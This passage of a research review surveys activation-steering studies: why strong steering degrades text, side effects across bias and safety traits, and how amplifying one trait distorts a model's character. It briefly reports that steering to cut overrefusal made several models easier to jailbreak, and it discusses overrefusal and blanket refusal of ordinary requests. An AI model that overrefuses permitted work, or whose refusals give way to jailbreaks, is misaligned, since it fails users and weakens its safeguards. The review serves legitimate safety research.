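The constant a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the trait, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Here is an invented case with m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 0.5, a = 1, k = 4 and the remaining constants set to zero:

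| Strength m | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 0.50 |

At first, preference rises almost in proportion to steering strength. Xu and colleagues call this the linear region. A transitional region follows, in which each increase adds less, and then a flat region in which preference hardly changes. Utility is highest near zero steering, falls as steering gets stronger, and eventually levels off too.

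Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is at right angles to whatever direction represents utility, so their utility formula has no separate term for the push itself. Under this assumption, all lost utility in the formula must come from falling validity, so a good fit can't confirm that it does.

### What a good fit can show

Xu and colleagues tested the formulas on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They didn't test only steering vectors. A linear part of a layer multiplies its input h by weights W and adds a constant b, and they treat each intervention as a change to one or both of these:

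output = (W + m × ΔW)h + (b + m × Δb)

Steering changes only the bias b, LoRA changes only the weight matrix W, and a local weight update can change both. When the researchers scaled up the trained change, LoRA and local weight updates gave curves much like those for steering, so the trade-off is not unique to steering. Developers normally run a LoRA update at its training strength, which may be one reason LoRA did less damage than a simple steering vector in earlier comparisons.

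The curves fit well. Most had an R² (the share of the variation in the measurements that a curve accounts for) above 0.95, and the averages for each method ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the curves are so flexible. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, counting the separate values for positive and negative steering. At high strength, preference keeps rising if p is below 0.5, levels off if p is 0.5, and falls back if p is higher, so the formula could have fitted any of these outcomes. The theories from Wolf and colleagues and from Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predict a loss for both positive and negative steering, without using a manifold.

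As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on one set of questions and used them to predict the results on another. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. Across all methods and both measures, 12 of 84 predictions had a negative R², which is worse than guessing the average. Eleven of those failures involved LoRA or weight updates. Nine of the 12 involved the AxBench concepts, which had only eight test questions each, so some of those nine may be noise.

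The decline in utility under steering is regular enough to predict from one set of questions to another. This regularity doesn't tell us what causes the decline, because Xu and colleagues never measure how far a steered activation lies from the manifold. They infer that distance from the same decline it is supposed to explain.

They also found that a slight push sometimes raised utility, and suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. This could explain the small improvements that Yang and colleagues saw with very weak steering, which the quadratic theories leave out. But that suggestion is hard to reconcile with the first assumption, that activations lie on or near the manifold for inputs the model handles well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large or diverse models may not have a well-structured manifold.

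### Measuring the distance from normal activations

How unusual an activation is depends on how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose they typically vary by 10 along one axis and by 1 along another. A push of 5 is then unremarkable along the first but extreme along the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each departure from the average by the normal variation in that direction, which gives 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

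*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to set the steering strength separately for each token. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and reduces them to the few dimensions in which they vary most. It then finds the distance within which 95% of these activations fall, and steers as strongly as possible without exceeding it. In tests on six models of up to 9 billion parameters, the steered text stayed coherent.

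The off-manifold account would predict this, but limiting the distance also limits the strength of the push, so a plain cap on the push's length might also have protected the text. The threshold doesn't mark a point of failure, since by construction 5% of normal activations lie beyond it. The distance also ignores any departure in the discarded dimensions.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the normal region as an ellipsoid. *Genesis Steering* (2026) explicitly assumes, for one of its proofs, that activations at the same distance are equally common. This assumption can be badly wrong if the region is curved. For example, if normal activations formed a ring, its centre would have a distance of zero even though no normal activation was near it.

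In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) model activations without assuming that their distribution has a particular shape. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise, on one billion activations from web text, and it learned to produce activations that closely resemble real ones. To correct a steered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should look more like a normal activation while keeping much of the steered meaning.

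They applied this correction to 500 randomly chosen SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods without the correction made the model repeat "the determination of the method for". With the correction, it wrote a grammatical sentence about a national association of official testing methods. Across the 500 features, the corrected text expressed more of the concept at the same level of fluency. The result was the same for three personas, including an evil one.

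Two further results make this the best evidence for the off-manifold account. In a test on sentiment, the correction helped most when the added vector was longer than a typical activation, which should make steered activations most abnormal. The correction also worked better when the diffusion model had more training and had learned normal activations more accurately. If the benefit came only from scrambling the activation a little, a better model of normal activations shouldn't have helped.

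However, the correction changes many things at once. It may happen to weaken a few directions that cause most of the damage, in which case distance itself wouldn't be the cause. Strong steering still harmed fluency with the correction, and in the evil persona examples that the researchers compare, both versions scored only 34 out of 100. The correction also raised the language model's perplexity by roughly 5% when applied to unsteered activations. And because it treats each token separately, it can't detect an activation that is normal in itself but wrong for the context, as in the pretzel recipe.

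### How normalisation shrinks the original content

Each part of a layer reads a copy of the residual stream that normalisation has rescaled to a standard length. Adding a vector to the stream therefore makes everything else smaller in that copy, although the stream itself still contains all of it.

Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and k times as long. By Pythagoras, the sum is √(1 + k²) times as long as the original. Rescaling it to the old length multiplies the original content by 1/√(1 + k²):

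| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | Original content after rescaling | Added concept after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

This is an illustration rather than a measurement. Real steering vectors aren't exactly perpendicular to every activation, and the model also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight when it normalises.

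Even so, the arithmetic suggests that steering may also do damage by shrinking the original content, which includes what the user asked and what the model has written so far. If only a third of that content remains, the later layers may have too little information about the task, even when the activation as a whole looks normal. This could explain irrelevant answers better than the off-manifold account does.

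The loss of original content seems too small to explain the early failures. The Eiffel Tower Llama had lost about half its fluency when the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, yet about 89% of the original content should remain at that strength. Unless the later layers are very sensitive to an 11% loss, something else must have contributed.

### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) study the two separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They measure direction by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. In the perpendicular case above, this cosine equals the value in the last column of the table.

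The researchers first tested whether models store a concept in the direction of their activations or in the length, using seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe distinguished truthful from untruthful answers 81.6% of the time. It did almost as well (81.1%) after the researchers set every activation to the same length. A probe that received only the length scored 53.8%, close to guessing. The other models and concepts gave similar results, so the information seems to lie almost entirely in the direction.

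This suggests that it would be safest to rotate the activation towards the concept and keep its length the same. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which introduces another steering method, restores the original length for this reason, on the premise that drift in length or direction is what makes steered text repetitive. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the idea by rotating activations to a fixed cosine and then multiplying their length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They report perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

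| Cosine with the steering vector | Length × 0.9 | Length kept | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

The angle of the steered activation matters far more than its length. Adding a perpendicular steering vector as long as the activation produces a cosine of roughly 0.7 with the steering direction. With the length kept fixed, going from a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by 19, and the average improvement in the steered trait fell from 6.7 to 3.5 percentage points. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8, though it was still 84 times its normal value. Strictly preserving the length is therefore not the safest choice under strong steering.

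The largest model, the 70B Llama, did worse than average: its perplexity rose 453-fold with the length kept and a cosine of 0.7. This conflicts with Braun and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate stronger steering, although the two studies measured different things. Macocco and colleagues note that several studies have found perplexity to be an unreliable guide to the quality of generated text, and here it measures only how well the steered model predicts existing text.

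Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation helps because it has room for both the concept and everything else. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation. Multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 enlarges the concept and the other content equally, and the next layer's rescaling removes the factor, so that layer should compute the same contribution as before. But the layer adds this contribution to a longer activation, so it makes less difference. If later layers respond badly to an abnormal input, the extra length would reduce the effect of their response. This explanation would fit the off-manifold account, but the study doesn't test it.

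Activation length did not always matter. Restoring each activation to its original length after applying ordinary CAA barely changed perplexity or task performance.

Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that distance alone causes the damage. They kept the length and the cosine fixed, and rotated only the rest of the activation by a small angle. Perplexity rose by about another 22%, although the strength of the concept hadn't changed. The rise was 15 to 21% when they rotated towards random directions, and 32 to 43% towards the directions in which activations normally vary most. A move in a high-variance direction is less unusual by the Mahalanobis measure than an equal move in a random one, so it should have done less damage. The high-variance directions probably carry more of the information the model is using. There were only two cases of each kind, so the result needs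 repeating.

### A few sensitive directions

The third explanation is that the later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures this using curvature, the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the steering vector. It calculates the loss on a first word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The directions with the largest second derivatives are the sharp ones, and a small change in the vector along them can have a large and erratic effect.

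The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviors (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal) and three layers per model, making 36 conditions. In each condition, the 15 sharpest directions together held only about 1 to 5% of the CAA vector's squared length, or 10 to 22% of its length. Yet steering with this part of the vector alone always reversed the intended effect, in the paper's sense that the model gave the unwanted first word a higher probability than the wanted one on 53 to 100% of inputs.

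That result is weaker than it sounds. Random directions also had reversal rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp part exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36. The measure, as the paper defines it, also doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference, so on some inputs the unwanted word may already have been more likely before steering.

The results for longer text are more convincing. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the CAA vector's squared length, and removing it reduced the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. In the refusal tests, steering with the sharp part alone at a strength of 5 made 70 to 100% of the output incoherent. A small part of a vector can therefore do a lot of damage even when the vector points mostly in a harmless direction.

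The sharp directions also barely overlapped with the directions along which activations normally vary most. The average cosine between the two sets was 0.077, about what two random sets would give. So how much activations vary along a direction poorly predicts how strongly the later layers react to it.

Researchers also edit activations to learn how a network works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common edits of this kind produce activations outside the normal distribution. This is harmless when the activations depart from normal in directions that later computation ignores. In other cases, the departure activates hidden pathways, which are mechanisms that normal inputs leave unused. The paper offers no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

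Hidden pathways could produce the intended behaviour, not just damage. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, researchers don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason. A vector that makes a model answer more honestly might therefore work through a mechanism that has little to do with the model's normal honesty, so its effect may not carry over to new situations.

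Curvature probably explains the first signs of damage better than it explains total collapse. The calculation used 12 prompts at a strength of 1, and second derivatives describe only what happens near the point where they are taken. The model may respond quite differently at high strength.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Stronger steering moves the activation further from normal, leaves less of its original content, and pushes it further along the sensitive directions. We can't distinguish the three explanations by varying only the steering strength, because these effects all grow together.

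Researchers could instead keep the length of the push fixed and vary its direction. They would need a measure of how abnormal the resulting activation is. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model's error could flag unusual activations, so it might serve. Derivatives like those in the curvature study would show how strongly the later layers react. If every push is perpendicular to the activation, normalisation shrinks the original content by the same amount each time. The explanations then predict different results:

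| Direction of the push | If distance causes the damage | If sensitivity causes it | If lost content causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, but later layers barely react | Large | Small | Same for both |
| Normal, but later layers react strongly | Small | Large | Same for both |

The model may fail partly because a push makes its internal state abnormal and partly because the push is in a sensitive direction, with the worst damage when both are true. Researchers should have the model write long answers and grade relevance separately from fluency, since the two may decline for different reasons.

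A second experiment could separate the effect of lost content from the effect of unusual activations. Researchers would replace the activations for a run of tokens with real ones from a different text, so that each activation would be normal but carry the wrong information. If the model then wrote fluent text on the wrong subject, lost content could explain why steered models wander off topic, but not why they produce gibberish. If it wrote gibberish, whether an activation fits its context would matter, as well as whether it is normal on its own.

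The formulas in *Why Steering Works* also allow a stricter test than they have had. The constants m₀ and L are supposed to reflect how the distance from the manifold changes along the steering direction. Researchers could measure that distance, use it to set the constants, and then compare the predicted loss of utility with the actual loss. A correct prediction would be much better evidence for the manifold than a curve fitted by adjusting eight or nine numbers.

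## Does alignment lie along a single direction?

Researchers have not found a single direction that makes a model more aligned in general. Directions for narrower traits, such as neutrality or refusal, usually change other traits too. These side effects can occur at moderate steering strengths, when the text is still coherent and scores on knowledge tests are normal. Some probably arise because the directions mix several things, which better methods might fix. Others seem to come from conflicts between the traits.

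### What a "bias awareness" feature does

Anthropic tested how its 29 features affect bias as well as capability. It measured social bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine categories of bias. Many BBQ questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. A biased model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype.

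Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, though we might expect such a feature to reduce gender bias. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though its label has nothing to do with age. MMLU scores hardly changed in this range.

Text that condemns a stereotype and text that repeats one could both activate a feature with this label, so amplifying the feature could push the model toward either behaviour. Anthropic also suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the benchmark would count as bias.

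Political features had similar side effects. On multiple-choice questions about immigration, the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9%. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration opinions often occur together in human writing, so the model may have learned to associate them.

A preliminary comparison with prompting supports this explanation. When Anthropic used prompts instead of features to influence answers on the same two topics, the off-target effects were about as large. If a written instruction about abortion also changes the model's answers about immigration, a purer abortion direction might not remove the link.

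A simpler explanation for the immigration feature's small effect may be that it was a poor feature to steer with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) works out which words each feature's direction favours and gives the feature two scores. The input score measures how well those words match the texts that activate the feature. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. The study covered only Gemma 2 models, but it suggests that choosing features by their labels, as Anthropic did, can easily go wrong.

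### Two features that did reduce bias

Two of Anthropic's features worked much as their labels suggest. Amplifying either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" within the same moderate range tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. Bias fell most for age, disability status and physical appearance.

Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ held steady. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

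This is unlikely to be luck. If each of the 29 features had an even chance of lowering bias in each category, independently of the other categories, we would expect about 0.06 features to lower it in all nine. The categories aren't independent, so the expected number would be higher, but finding two such features with fitting labels would still be a surprising coincidence.

This is the best evidence that one direction can improve several alignment-related traits at once, but it's weaker than nine separate improvements would be, because all nine categories use the same kind of question. A model that answered "there isn't enough information" more often would look less biased in every category. That habit could also explain why accuracy fell slightly under the neutrality feature, since some BBQ questions do contain the answer.

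A separate feature for political neutrality shows how hard neutrality is to measure. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 24% and the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. But a model that chose between two answers at random would also pick each one 50% of the time, so a score of 50% doesn't show whether the model is balanced or confused.

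### Side effects across nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects much more widely. Their benchmark has 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviour (such as sycophancy) and normative judgment (moral dilemmas and political opinions). They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods, including CAA. Each time, they tried to reduce either hallucination, bias or the refusal of harmful requests, then tested the model on the rest of the benchmark.

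They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

The average covers the datasets outside the area the steering was meant to change. Squaring gives large changes more weight. For example, changes of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points have an ordinary average of 4 but an entanglement of 5.3. Improvements count as much as losses, and random variation between runs also counts. The number therefore measures how much else changed, not how much got worse.

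Social behaviour and normative judgment changed the most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. The steering was fairly gentle, because the researchers had discarded any setting that shifted the model's predictions too far on ordinary instructions. A developer who checked only capability would have concluded that the steering did almost no harm.

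Some individual changes were far larger than these averages. Scores for social behaviour fell by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma's opinions left and Llama's right. If faithfulness to a text were generally linked to political opinion, both models should have moved the same way, so these vectors probably encode something specific to each model.

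Even within one model, two vectors for the same goal can have opposite side effects. To try to stop Llama from inventing facts, the researchers found one vector with CAA and another with PCA, which takes the main direction of variation among the examples. The PCA vector also made Llama contradict the supplied text less often, while the CAA vector made it do so more often. At least one of these side effects must therefore come from how the researchers found the vector.

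The bias results also suggest that Anthropic's success was narrower than it seemed. Siu and colleagues tested implicit bias with BBQ and explicit bias by asking models whether they agreed with toxic statements about social groups. In one setting, reducing Qwen's implicit bias increased its explicit bias. A direction that reduces bias in all nine BBQ categories might therefore make a model more likely to agree with toxic statements.

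The benchmark provides less evidence about amplifying harmlessness, because Siu and colleagues only tested removing refusal. They didn't test adding it because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything. Their unsteered models also refused nearly all harmful requests, which left little to improve. Blanket refusal is itself a severe off-target effect, since it makes the model useless for ordinary requests.

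### Precise on ordinary tests, less safe under attack

A model that refuses harmful requests will often refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to reduce this overrefusal and asked whether it changed anything else. They use the word "specificity" for changing only the intended trait, and test it in three ways:

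- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K.
- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour survives. In this case, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robustness specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under unusual conditions, such as when someone adds a jailbreak to the harmful request.

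They tested five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The examples used to build the vectors included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, which gave 2,500 prompts. These are the results before and after steering with a mean-difference vector:

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe on harmful requests | Safe when a jailbreak is added |
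|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The steering worked, and the models still refused most harmful requests in their plain form. But every model became easier to jailbreak, and the other four methods had the same problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports a loss of 35 to 55% relative to the starting score of 55%, or 19 to 30 percentage points. *Steering Externalities*, a 2026 conference paper, also concludes that steering for benign goals can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

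General specificity mostly held too, though the tests weren't very sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy fell 7 points with the mean-difference vector, and even a drop that large could have been due to chance.

To find out why jailbreaks became more effective, Goyal and Daumé compared Qwen's activations on different kinds of prompt. Adding a jailbreak moved the activation for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose the model scores how harmful each request looks and refuses anything above 5. A plain harmful request scores 9, while the prop-knife question and a jailbroken harmful request both score 6. Steering that raises the threshold to 7 lets the prop-knife question through and still stops the plain harmful request, but it also lets the jailbroken one through.

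If this is right, more precise steering along the same direction wouldn't help, because both kinds of request lie in the same place. Telling them apart would require other information. The comparison comes from one layer of one model, reduced to two dimensions, so the two kinds of request may well differ in ways it doesn't show.

One of the five methods is designed to protect genuine refusal by making the overrefusal direction perpendicular to the genuine refusal direction. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 for the mean-difference vector. The smaller drop may have a cause other than the perpendicular direction, since this method also removes a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector.

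Goyal and Daumé found a similar trade-off when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The models followed the text more faithfully and could still answer from memory when there was no text, but they were also more easily misled by irrelevant text. Whether trusting the text helps depends on what it contains, and a constant push increases that trust regardless of the content.

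### Does overlap between directions predict side effects?

Steering along one direction may have side effects because that direction overlaps with others. If the cosine between the honesty and refusal directions is 0.3, a push of 10 along the honesty direction also moves the activation by 3 along the refusal direction. If overlap explains the side effects, developers could find a vector's side effects just by comparing it with other vectors.

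Raj tested this with the seven behaviours from the original CAA work, steering one behaviour and measuring another. He did this for all 42 ordered pairs, at seven depths in each of four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Each steering vector was scaled to a fifth of the length of a typical activation at that depth. Raj then compared the cosine between each pair of vectors with the change in the measured behaviour.

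The rank correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was positive in all four models and very unlikely to be due to chance. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overlap is therefore a weak predictor of whether steering one behaviour will increase or decrease another, and it gives almost no information about how much.

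The side effects were small, which may have hidden some of the relationship. On average, they changed the probability of the relevant answer by about 4 percentage points at the depth where they were largest, and by less than 2 points at other depths.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found much the same on a larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and could reliably steer about 50 of them in each model. They steered each of these at five strengths, none high enough to make the text degenerate, and had another language model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

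Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. Low overlap with the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

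Overlap can't be the whole explanation. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so if overlap alone were responsible, steering towards each trait would change the other in the same direction. But in Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18 to 26% of the pairs in which both effects were statistically clear.

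Later layers can produce such a reversal by transforming the added vector. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector is (0, 1), so they don't overlap. A few layers later, the first has become (1, 0.5) and the second (−0.5, 1). If the first number still represents thoroughness and the second still represents uncertainty, steering towards thoroughness raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5.

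Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects. They used unsteered text to estimate how activations change between the layer where they add the vector and a later layer, and trained a linear probe to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was worse at predicting the size of side effects. Knowing which behaviours were easily disturbed in general helped more with that.

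The 67 behaviours also tended to change together. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. In unsteered answers, no single pattern accounted for more than 10% of the variation, so steering seems to create most of this one. For example, a vector meant to increase initiative may partly be a vector for writing fuller explanations.

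All of these scores depend on the judge. A second language model agreed with it closely, but human raters matched its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. The study is therefore more reliable as evidence that steering has widespread side effects than as a guide to what each one is.

### Conflicting traits or impure directions?

These results could mean that alignment consists of many dispositions that partly conflict, so no single direction can control it. Alternatively, current methods may find directions that mix alignment with other features, and better methods would separate them.

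Impurity clearly explains some of the side effects, because CAA and PCA had opposite side effects when used for the same goal in the same model. The shift towards longer or shorter answers also looks like a common contaminant that researchers could try to remove. But about half of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found were largely unchanged after they removed the length shift from their measurements.

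If the superposition hypothesis is right, some overlap between directions is unavoidable, which may also limit how well a direction can isolate one behavior. Siu and colleagues suggest this overlap as a possible cause of entanglement but don't test it. Anthropic hoped that a larger sparse autoencoder would give features with fewer off-target effects, but hadn't tested that either. Even directions that don't overlap can interact in later layers, so making the vectors perpendicular wouldn't be enough to prevent side effects.

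Cleaner directions may also show that what looked like one trait is several. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user are functionally independent in language models. A developer could therefore reduce flattery without making the model disagree with correct statements, but a complete set of alignment directions would be larger than the usual labels suggest.

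Traits would still conflict even if each had its own direction that could be amplified without affecting the others. If a user shares a bad poem, an honest reply criticises it, while an encouraging one praises it. A good reply can do some of both, but the right balance depends on the user and the situation. Amplifying the honesty direction by a fixed amount would make the reply blunter whether the user is a professional poet or a child.

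The evidence against a single alignment direction is stronger than the evidence against clean directions for narrow traits. Anthropic's neutrality features show that a narrow direction can be useful even if it has some side effects. The strongest candidate for a broader direction would be one that represents a whole character, such as the Assistant Axis, because a well-trained assistant already balances honesty against tact and helpfulness against caution.

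## What happens to the model's character when one trait is amplified?

Amplifying one trait tends to make a model show it where it doesn't belong, and amplifying it strongly enough can change the model's stated identity. Weak amplification often leaves the rest of the character intact, because the model still responds to the situation. Most of the evidence comes from short exchanges, so we know much less about whether a steered model's character stays stable over a long conversation.

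### Coherent character and coherent text

A model has a coherent character if its identity (what it takes itself to be), values (what it will and won't do) and manner (how it talks) stay stable across contexts. A model can lose this coherence and still write coherent text. Golden Gate Claude, for example, described itself as a bridge but still wrote good English. The coherence scores in most steering studies would not reflect such a change in identity if the answer were otherwise well written and relevant.

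A person with a stable character still behaves differently in different situations. A doctor may be blunt with colleagues and gentle with frightened patients, but the way her behaviour depends on the situation stays the same.

### Why a constant push can produce a caricature

The main argument against amplifying a good trait is that constant amplification adds the same amount of it everywhere, while a good character shows the trait when the situation calls for it.

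Take caution as the trait. Suppose the model gives each request a score for how much it needs a safety warning: 2 for mixing cleaning products, 0 for painting a ceiling and −3 for making pancakes. Steering adds a constant p to every score, and the chance of a warning is

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + p)))

With these invented numbers, the chances are:

| Push p | Mixing cleaning products | Painting a ceiling | Making pancakes |
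|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

At p = 1, the model is more cautious but still treats the requests very differently. At p = 6, it warns in response to almost every request. The scores are still as far apart as before, but this barely affects how often the model warns because the chance of a warning can't exceed 100%. Clamping would go further and remove the differences along that direction.

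Defenders of steering can reply that the later layers still have access to everything else in the activation, including what the user asked. The first two rows of the table fit this reply, as do experiments such as Raj's, in which moderate steering worked. The argument therefore implies that the trait will spread to more and more unsuitable situations as the push gets stronger, not that every constant push ruins a character.

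A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, compares amplifying a trait in a model to human obsession. Its author thinks weak steering resembles an intrusive thought, which most people find unpleasant but don't act on, while strong steering resembles obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion. People who wash their hands until the skin is damaged care a great deal about hygiene, but they aren't healthier for it. The author also points out that Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge at inappropriate moments rather than strategically guiding conversations towards it, as an agent with a real goal might have done.

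One commenter saw no good reason to expect steering to resemble either disorder. Another found the comparison with humans unconvincing because chemical signals in the brain look a lot like steering vectors. A reply pointed out that the brain releases these signals itself, in response to what is happening, and has probably learned to work with them. A researcher adds a steering vector regardless of what is happening. The comparison with obsession is only an analogy, but this difference supports the argument about constant pushes.

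### What persona vectors can and can't turn up

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits. The humorous and "loser" vectors that Izawa and colleagues made from contrasting system prompts are persona vectors.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made ten persona vectors for Qwen2.5 7B, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. These are six of the ten:

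| Trait | No steering | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The traits that a developer would most want to amplify already scored close to the maximum of 100. Pushing the model towards dependability at a multiplier of 2 even lowered its dependability score slightly. Because a dependable answer and an obsessively dependable one can both score near 100, the trait scores wouldn't show whether these vectors had turned the model into a caricature of a reliable assistant.

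Amplifying one trait also changed others. At a multiplier of 2, the "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, from 2.8 to 18.2. Feng and colleagues reasonably stress that the side effect was less than a fifth of the main effect and was predictable because the two vectors overlap, but carelessness still rose to more than six times its original score. The side effect was much smaller for another pair of traits. With a constant push towards being outgoing, varying the push towards compassion changed the outgoing score by only about one point.

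Amplifying a trait can affect a model's values as well as its manner. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3%. A vector that made the model more inventive raised that to 29.8%, while one that made it more nervous lowered it to 21.1%. Neither vector was meant to affect safety, though differences this small may partly be chance.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested a much larger set of 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and also found traits that had little room to increase. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both models. So were empathy and trustworthiness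 when the models answered as clinicians.

Steering strengthened exaggerated styles the most. In Qwen3 8B, the five traits that rose most were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (an overly close relationship with a patient). In gpt-oss-20b, they included excessive validation and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from the character that training produced.

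This weakens the case for amplifying alignment in a model that already behaves well. It matters less for a poorly trained model, which may have more room to improve. Gpt-oss-20b produced the scores, and in half of the study it was grading its own answers. The researchers also didn't check whether random vectors would have had similar effects.

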